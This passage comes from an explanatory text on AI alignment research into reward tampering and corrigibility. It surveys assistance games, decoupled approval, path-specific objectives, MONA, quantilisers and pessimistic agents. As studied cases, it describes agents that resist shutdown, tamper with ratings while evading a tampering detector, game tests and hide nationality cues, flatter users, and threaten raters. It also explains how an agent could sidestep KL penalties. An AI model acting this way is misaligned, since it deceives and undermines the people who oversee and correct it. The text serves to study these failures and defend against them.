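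The human cannot stop the robot with orders, even an order to shut down, because the robot treats them only as evidence about θ, and its formula gives the risky action a value of at least 2 whatever θ is. This disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's average score by 2.5 points, while all other cases together raise it by at most 1.9, so the human would do better without the robot.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. That works until the faulty robot finds a route on which nobody can give the order. Carey concludes that a shutdown system should be a small module whose code people can verify, and should work even when much of the rest of the program is wrong.

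Russell's general answer to such errors is to have the robot assign some probability to every logically possible preference. A robot that allowed for a reversed sign in its own formula could take the shutdown order as evidence of that error. Carey replies that no machine can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to rely on shortcuts, which can also contain errors. His reply is persuasive for an off-switch, because people need one most when the designers have overlooked something.

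Later work has spelled out how much the machine must get right. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game obeys shutdown requests properly under four conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can switch themselves off or rewire their own rewards. It proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make all such agents meet five standard criteria for accepting correction. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task.

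### Deference that ends

A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. If the hotel assistant becomes sure that the booking is worth somewhere between 0 and +60, booking at once and asking first are both worth 30, and any small drawback to asking makes booking at once the better choice. The garden robot's reason to leave its owner alone can disappear in the same way. If it is already 95% sure that she wants gravel, a thumbs-down lowers this only to about 68%. It will lay gravel whatever she answers, so it loses nothing by forcing her answer.

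Russell considers this harmless if the robot gives the true preferences some probability from the start, because it will then become surer only as it becomes more accurate, and its owner will never want to switch it off. The danger comes when the robot has ruled out the true preferences in advance. If it is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its owner and the true value is 12 cents, it will eventually become certain of 25 cents. It will then resist correction as a machine with a fixed goal would, and its goal will be wrong. Similarly, a robot that has never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky would turn it orange to improve the climate slightly.

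A robot can also be temporarily impossible to correct even when its list of possibilities is complete. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a block on the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while for the other shape a block on top is equally good. A standard robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were working alone. If it initially gives the right shape a probability of b, seeing her place a block on the side raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.3 that is about 0.46, so the robot still thinks the other shape is likelier and completes it. Whenever b is below 1/3, no move she makes can prevent the robot from completing the wrong shape.

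A robot does better if it expects her to choose her moves partly to communicate. It reasons that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the other shape, so when she puts it on the side, the robot immediately knows which shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to solve a class of assistance games exactly.

### A recording of the human

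An assistant observes its user's choices only through what its cameras, microphones and message logs record. A version of Cohen's argument about the box and the camera therefore applies here, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect a similar failure in machines that only approximately solve an assistance game. A machine that aimed to please the person in the recordings rather than the woman herself could edit them to show her delighted with gravel.

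Everitt and Hutter give the same warning about inverse reinforcement learning in its simplest form. An agent that infers preferences from behaviour may alter what it senses so that the evidence points to preferences it can satisfy more easily. The definition of the assistance game excludes this, since the payoff depends on the human's own θ. But a designer has to implement that definition in a machine that may represent the world in a form nobody can read. Everitt and Hutter consider that very hard for neural networks, so they state their restriction in terms of the agent's predictions, which designers can query.

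### Hiding information for the user's benefit

One might expect an assistant that shares its user's goals to show her everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, with Russell among the authors, prove that the best assistant sometimes gives her less information than it could at no extra cost. They find three reasons:

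- **To send a message.** If the assistant knows something that she doesn't, and its actions are its only means of telling her, it may have to hide one fact to convey a more important one.
- **To find out what she wants.** Say one hotel is quiet and serves a good breakfast, and another is central. If she cares a lot about breakfast, she picks the first, and the assistant learns nothing about whether she values quiet. If it hides the breakfast, her choice is more revealing.
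- **To prevent mistakes.** Someone who chooses worse when faced with more detail may do better with less.

The second reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, or if she plays the game perfectly. The first is less alarming than it seems, because Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole withholds nothing, even if some individual actions withhold something. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she will be less certain.

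The third reason is the most troubling in practice, because it leaves the machine to judge how much its user can handle. The user would also find it hard to tell this assistant from one that hides its failures to win a better rating, since both can keep the same information from her.

### Preferences that change

Treating ratings as evidence removes the incentive to falsify them, but a machine could still change what the owner wants and then satisfy her new wants. Russell addressed this problem in 2017, writing that if the robot is designed to maximise the human's *original* reward function, giving her a new one that is easier to maximise "does not do the robot any good".

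This closes the loophole but holds people to their old preferences, as happened to Derek, the reluctant poet. By 2019 Russell had moved away from this approach, writing that machines should serve the current preferences of people now alive and should not treat any preferences as permanent. But a machine that serves current preferences can again have an incentive to change them.

Russell tentatively proposes that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, meaning their preferences about how their preferences should change. Someone might accept changes that come from travelling, debating or thinking hard alone, and reject changes that come from a feed designed to make her predictable. Russell insists that these must be preferences about the process of change, not its result. A woman who says she would like to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, but lacks the ability to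 act on that preference.

Russell calls a process preference-neutral if people do not expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction. He admits that people will disagree about which processes qualify, and that neutrality is not enough. A blow to the head might be neutral in this sense, but few people would expect it to improve their preferences. He is also wary of nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards saving more or eating better, because nudges rest on the assumption that everybody has the same idea of a better life. He advises extreme caution about using machines to deliberately improve human preferences.

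Meta-preferences could distinguish Bob, whom the recommender system turned into a conspiracy theorist, from Diana, who was glad of her exercise reminders, if the two differ in which influences they accept. But meta-preferences are preferences too, so a machine that has to learn them from a woman it talks to every day could also influence them, for example by persuading her that its advice is a neutral process. Russell offers the idea as one possible solution and does not formalise it or prove anything about it.

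### How far researchers have built it

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, uses a game set in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns the pair +1 and each wrong one −1.

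A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, the blocks it placed were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero's search method. One part of its network predicts the plan, another predicts the human's next move, and the search uses both predictions to choose an action.

The assistant needs a model of a person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained models to imitate them. These models predicted people's moves well but built too slowly. Models that played to win built much faster than people. A mixture of imitation and planning came closest to human performance. The table compares assistants that worked with this simulated builder.

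| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the builder needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players gave the assistance-game version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others. The study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, which the researchers thought did not fit the game.

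To reduce noise in training, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a variant that rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They point out in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They also outline how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task description and judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would get no reward for fooling the simulated user. However, the judge's verdict would still be a reward signal, and a chatbot trained on it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In Minecraft, a program can check the work by counting blocks against the plan, but no program can check a letter of condolence this way.

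*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models in a form that needs no training. Its system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask its user a question or act. It makes the same calculation as the hotel assistant, but a language model supplies the numbers. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how she would answer a question in each case. It asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the trouble of answering.

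On a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, it often acted without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

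*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that let a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

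The Minecraft and household experiments measured how helpful the assistants were, but gave them no way to force a user's answer or falsify the record of it. Russell's central prediction that such a machine would decline to do either therefore still rests on the mathematics.

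## Training that gives no credit for influencing the rater

Russell's remedy gives the machine a different goal. Other proposals still have it maximise human ratings but change which ratings count, so that an action gets no credit for its effect on the rater. In the break-even calculation, a system sought control because a controlled rater gave it a reward of 1 per round and an uncontrolled one gave 0.8. If the system never gets credit for the extra 0.2, control is not worth seeking, however many rounds it plans for.

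### Which path to cut

Researchers often plan such defences with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what can affect what. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it maximises, and circles for everything else. For the garden robot, which its owner scores every evening, the diagram contains two routes from action to reward:

- robot's action → garden → score
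- robot's action → owner's standards → score

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, which includes the rocks and diamonds example. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The designers of the garden robot therefore want to keep the path that passes through the garden's condition and cut the one that passes through the owner's standards. A diagram can show that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence something, but it can't show that the agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

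Cutting an arrow in the diagram removes the robot's effect on its owner from the calculation that determines the robot's behaviour, but the robot still affects her.

### Scoring plans by today's standards

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the credit for influencing the rater from the agent's planning. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores that future with its current reward function, even if the plan would change the function. At step k it maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t, and Θₖ and Θₜ are the reward function's settings at steps k and t. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

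In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the settings start at +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, and the agent can flip them. When one diamond and two rocks are within reach, two of the agent's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Reward per step, by the settings in force at the time | Reward per step, by the starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond setting, then bring in everything | 3 | 1 |

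An ordinary agent flips the setting, but an agent that plans by the starting settings does not. The starting settings are wrong, though, so the user must also be able to correct them. Whether the agent lets her depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to protect its current settings, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current settings would govern everything it does later, it has no reason to avoid her, and after her correction it gathers diamonds as intended.

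Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between these versions to the designers, who must decide whether to protect the reward function from accidents or keep it easy to change. An agent that ignores future corrections can contradict itself, carrying rocks into the goal area and later carrying them out again. It also can't prepare for a correction it could have predicted, so it may be less careful about side effects.

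The rule works better when the rater is a program rather than a person. Planning requires scores for many imagined futures, more than a person could rate, so developers would have to use a learned model of her ratings. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world, but a person's standards affect how she behaves. Suppose the owner scores her garden on tidiness. A robot that plans by this standard would benefit from making her obsessed with tidiness, because she would then stop leaving tools on the lawn. It would therefore have a reason to change her even though her later scores don't count.

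Nor does the rule cover lies about the work, such as the false booking message, for which Everitt and colleagues propose separate designs.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out what reward an action brings only by taking it. If the action falsifies its own reward, the learner has no other source to check that reward against. For example, a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower can observe the shower's reward only while standing in it, when the sensor is faulty.

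Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper on corrupted reward proposes *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose the robot gets feedback about the kitchen and the shower while in three different places, and knows that its sensor is faulty in at most one of those places.

| Where the robot is | Reported reward for the kitchen | Reported reward for the shower |
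|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

The feedback the robot gets in the kitchen matches the feedback it gets in the hall, so the feedback in the shower must be faulty. With ordinary feedback, the robot would hear only about the room it was in, so it would get a 1 in the kitchen and a 1 in the shower and could not tell which to doubt.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. If at most q places give false reports, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it hears about each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, because most of those places must then be reporting truthfully. If the agent then aims at the true reward, the gap between its average reward and the best possible average shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that false reports depend on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about.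 That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues expect a rater's irrationality to need different assumptions.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the rater to evaluate the other. Training uses only her answer, which should reflect how good the action would be in the long run.

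To see why this works, suppose an agent can either do honest work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently chooses each option half the time.

| Action it takes | Action she rates | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Button | 0 |
| Button | Work | 11 |
| Button | Button | 10 |

Ordinary training always rates the action taken, so work is rated 1, pressing the button is rated 10, and the agent learns to press the button. With decoupling, the average rating is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for work and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for the button. The agent still presses the button sometimes, but doing so adds the same 10 points to the rating of either action, so work keeps its true lead of 1.

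The proof has the same structure. If the rater's honest approval of action k is δ(k) and tampering adds c, the average change in the network's weights is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)]

The terms separate because the agent draws k independently of the action that caused c. The last factor is always zero because a policy cannot make every action more probable at once, so the tampering term is zero too.

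Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The agents in the table used one family of learning algorithms, except the ordinary agents, which used a different one.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
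| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with ratings the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is presumably accidental, because that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval did no worse. The detector results show that the obvious alternative, punishing tampering, can fail. The detector caught every case in an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

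In this experiment, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards supplied the approval, rather than people. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A human rater would have to predict the long-run value of an action that nobody took. Uesato and colleagues also think their main assumption, that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating only when the rater is judging that same action.

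### Leaving the rater's reaction out of the calculation

A more direct approach is to make the agent indifferent to what happens to the rater. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes techniques that let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. Other techniques in the paper make an agent behave as if an event could never happen, or switch it to a new reward function as if it had not expected the change.

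Compensating points can produce such a smooth change of reward function. Suppose the garden robot earns points for gravel, and its owner may switch it to earning them for roses. It expects 10 more points if she leaves it alone and 6 if she switches it, so it gains 4 by talking her out of switching. If the designers add 4 points whenever she switches it, the robot expects 10 either way and gains nothing by influencing her decision. But it then also has no reason to keep the switch working or to save space for roses.

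*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world by editing its planning model. In the extreme case, the designer deletes every reward from the model, and the agent becomes indifferent to its task as well. The difficulty is removing the motive to influence the rater while keeping the motives that make the agent useful.

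Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. The agent scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so the agent gets no credit for effects that pass through that part.

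In their simplest example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. By that evaluation, barging gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way round for a reward of 1. It will not push the person in to get the ice cream, but it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

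A penalty for barging would have worked equally well here, because the designers know what is wrong with barging. But they seldom know which changes in a rater's standards deserve a penalty. With the path-specific method, they do not have to rank her possible standards, though they still have to estimate how her standards would have developed without the agent's influence. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine this without further assumptions, so designers need a simulation or an approximation. The crudest approximation is to assume that her standards never change.

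Removing an AI's incentive to influence people may also fail to prevent harmful influence. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a set of content recommenders whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as "delicate", so that training gave no credit for changing them, made the preferences drift more slowly. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But the preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random.

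The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning robust to unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward-function optimisation and decoupled approval can be seen as special cases of their recipe, and point out that both depend on the same assumption. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. A rater who spends every day with one assistant may have less protection against its influence.

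### Shortening the horizon

In the apple experiment, rewarding agents with approval of the action taken cut tampering from 78% to 18%, even without decoupling. Those agents were trained with a discount factor of 0, so the later effects of an action earned them nothing. This is called myopic training. The agents tampered when they came across the blocks while gathering apples, but they did not go looking for them. A garden robot trained this way gets no credit in autumn for getting its owner used to gravel in spring.

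An agent can also be myopic over a longer period. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, an agent for the sealed room that Cohen discussed in his interview. BoMAI tries to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so power over the outside world would come too late to help it. The paper presents BoMAI as the first reinforcement learning algorithm, to its authors' knowledge, that is indifferent in the limit to gaining such power.

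"In the limit" means that the result describes how the agent eventually behaves, so it does not rule out dangerous behaviour early on. The algorithm also needs more computation than any real machine could supply, so its designers can only hope that practical systems will borrow its features. A more basic problem for Russell's purposes is that the rater is inside the room, so any control the agent gains over her before the door opens still increases its reward.

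A myopic agent is bad at anything that requires preparation, unless someone else plans ahead for it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that a human overseer could do this planning. His *approval-directed* agent takes whichever action it expects the overseer to rate most highly. She approves of buying bricks today because she can see that they will be used to build a wall, and the agent needs no goal beyond getting her approval today.

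### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a method for training neural networks at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens later flows back to a. In a causal influence diagram, the agent therefore has a possible motive to influence its current state and the current values of rᴵ and rᴬ, but no later state or reward.

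MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two in the table used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, in episodes of only two steps.

| Setting | Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|---|
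| Test-driven development | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem | Broader tests and better programs |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone gave the nationality away | More neutral summaries |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box placed in front of the camera, then two boxes pushed in | One box pushed in |

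In the programming setting, the ordinary model learned to write the same easy test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on tests the researchers had held back. Both models received the same feedback at each step, but in ordinary training the reward for passing the tests also reinforced writing easy ones.

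In the artificial loan data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never caught it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance.

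*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid, from data that the MONA team released. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, which shows that MONA can remove the behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

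### What MONA costs

The overseer has to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens if she does see. In the loan setting, they based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The hacking returned even though the training was still myopic, as the model in training soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality without being told to.

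This requirement conflicts with Silver and Sutton's plan, which is to base rewards on the actual consequences of an agent's actions because experts fail to appreciate unfamiliar strategies. MONA is designed to give up those strategies. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Such an agent can still improve on its teachers to some extent. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

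Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct. As a compromise, developers can also credit an action for rewards that come a few steps later. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but when the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera again.

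The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox came from a computed solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, using one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to push one box into a hole is unlikely to master the harder trick with the camera.

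MONA also does not protect against motives that training did not reward. An assistant that pleases customers to protect some other goal may plan many steps ahead even if training gives it no credit for doing so.

### Flattery within a single answer

Suppose the flight assistant compliments a customer on her choice of destination, and she rates that message higher as a result. The compliment raises the rating without any later step. The table compares it with a slower strategy, in which the assistant spends weeks making her easier to please.

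| Defence | Compliment that raises the present rating | Gradual change that raises later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Pays, if today's reward function favours compliments | Later ratings earn nothing |
| Decoupled approval | Pays, if the compliment is in the message she rates | Earns nothing |
| Path-specific objectives | Earns nothing, if designers can isolate its effect on her | Earns nothing, but may happen anyway |
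| Boxed agent | Pays | Pays until the door opens |
| MONA | Pays | Earns nothing |

Decoupled approval removes one kind of flattery. If the assistant sends a charming message and the customer then rates a different draft, her good mood would benefit any draft she might have rated. But when the draft she is rating contains a compliment, she reads the compliment while judging the draft, and decoupling cannot separate the reading from the judging. Such a compliment is a self-aggrandizing action of the kind that Uesato and colleagues exclude.

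Path-specific objectives could in principle deal with this by treating her mood as delicate. The assistant would then earn the rating she would have given in the mood she was in before she read the message. But she reads the compliment and the correct departure time in the same message, so designers would have to predict how she would react to the time without the compliment, perhaps by having someone rate a copy with the compliments removed. That might work for an opening line of praise, but hardly for an answer that flatters her by agreeing with her.

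Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because choosing a pleasing answer over a true one takes only a single step. Standard RLHF is evidence for this. Its episodes are single answers, so it is already close to myopic, yet chatbots trained with it still flatter their users.

Farquhar and colleagues would leave such cases to methods that help raters judge each answer better. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed one such method, which shows raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. A customer who saw herself turned away at the airport would not give the false booking a thumbs-up. But raters are then judging outcomes, and MONA excludes such feedback because it rewards an agent for arranging what raters will see. Developers who use simulated consequences to reduce flattery may therefore bring back an incentive for longer schemes.

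## Weaker optimisation, AI without goals, and legal limits

MONA changes which rewards count, but training still pushes the system towards the highest score it can find. Other proposals are to weaken that push, build AI that has no score to maximise, or legally bar developers from building the most dangerous agents.

### Choosing at random among good actions

When a score contains errors, the highest-scoring plan often exploits them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore designed the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. Its designers choose a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

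Suppose the flight assistant can send any of 1,000 messages, and that a human travel agent would be equally likely to send each one. One of them manipulates the customer. She rates it 1, but its true reward is −10. The other 999 are honest, and their ratings equal their true rewards, which are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9.

| How the assistant chooses | Chance of manipulation | Average true reward of honest messages | Average true reward overall |
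|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 0.90 | −0.19 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | – | −10 |

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of imitating the travel agent when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no strategy within such a limit on expected harm does better. Little value is lost here, since the honest messages average 0.86 and the best one is worth 0.90. But if the manipulative message did ten times as much harm, the assistant that picks from the top 10% would average −0.15, compared with 0.35 for the travel agent. To set q, designers need some idea of how bad the worst action could be.

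A reader's comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions at random and taking the best, which is simpler and works almost as well. With N = 10, the assistant sends the manipulative message about 1% of the time, as it does with q = 0.1.

Taylor found that quantilisers do badly when they choose repeatedly. Over 100 customers, the assistant with q = 0.1 has a 63% chance of sending the manipulative message at least once, compared with about 10% for the travel agent.

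Quantilisers also offer little protection against flattery. If 100 of the 1,000 messages flatter the customer and those score highest, the assistant with q = 0.1 flatters her every time. The intuition behind the guarantee, according to *When to use quantilization*, is that designers may overlook strange failures, but their score should already penalise the mistakes people often make. Customers' ratings don't meet that condition, because people often flatter each other and often reward flattery. A quantiliser is better suited to preventing threats and takeovers, which are rare in human behaviour.

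### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the pessimistic agent that Cohen offered as an exception to his argument about reward. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, then selects the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and follows the plan with the highest score.

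Suppose the garden robot has never threatened its owner, and two models fit everything it has seen. Model A, which has a probability of 97%, predicts that a threat would bring top ratings from then on. Model B, which has a probability of 3%, predicts that a threat would end all reward for ever.

| Plan | Reward per round, model A | Reward per round, model B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
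| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Threaten the owner | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

An ordinary agent acts on the average across its models and threatens her. An agent that must consider enough models to cover 99% of its belief has to include model B, so it works honestly. If it only had to cover 95%, it would consider only model A and threaten her.

Cohen and Hutter prove that sufficient pessimism has this effect in general. For any event that has never happened, there is a model like B, which agrees with the true model until the event and predicts zero reward afterwards. No observation made before the event can favour the true model over this one. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

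(1 − share of belief covered) / (initial probability of the model like B)

If the agent initially gives that model a probability of 1% and considers models that cover 99.99% of its belief, the chance is at most 1%. Designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the agent's models must be rich enough to detect them. The same limits of evidence that led Cohen's other agent to the camera hypothesis help people here.

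Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be human. The agent tends to let the mentor act when she seems likely to get much more reward than its worst-case estimate for itself, and it always does so when that estimate is zero for every plan. Over time it defers to her less and less, and it eventually gets at least as much reward as she does. It can also get more. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½, the agent learns to favour heads.

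The proof protects people only from events without precedent, so once a mentor has flattered the owner, it no longer rules out flattery by the agent. The agent would also take far too much computation to run, so researchers need approximations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to language models that write N answers and submit the one that a reward model scores highest. The method lowers the score of any answer unlike the language model's usual ones, because the reward model is least reliable on those answers.

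### Staying close to a trusted model

Most developers already use a milder form of caution, the drift penalty β·D in RLHF. For a language model π with starting point π₀, the drift is

D = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x)), summed over all outputs x

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Among the flight assistant's 1,000 messages, the manipulative one then has a probability of about 2% when β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% when β = 0.01.

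The penalty is reassuring if the starting point is a trusted person, because anything she would never do has a probability of zero and so incurs an infinite penalty. But a chatbot's starting point is a network that predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which Russell and Hutter co-wrote, shows that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out much. If it gives a threat a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for making the threat is only log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, even if no human in its data would ever have made one.

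Their proof concerns an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. It runs as follows:

1. Take any program that describes how the trusted people behave. A slightly longer program describes people who behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and who then do whatever brings the most reward.
2. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits. The predictor then gives the longer program 2⁻²⁰ of the shorter one's weight, or about one in a million.
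3. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same data, so no amount of training lowers that ratio.
4. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward. Its penalty for everything it does afterwards comes to at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats.

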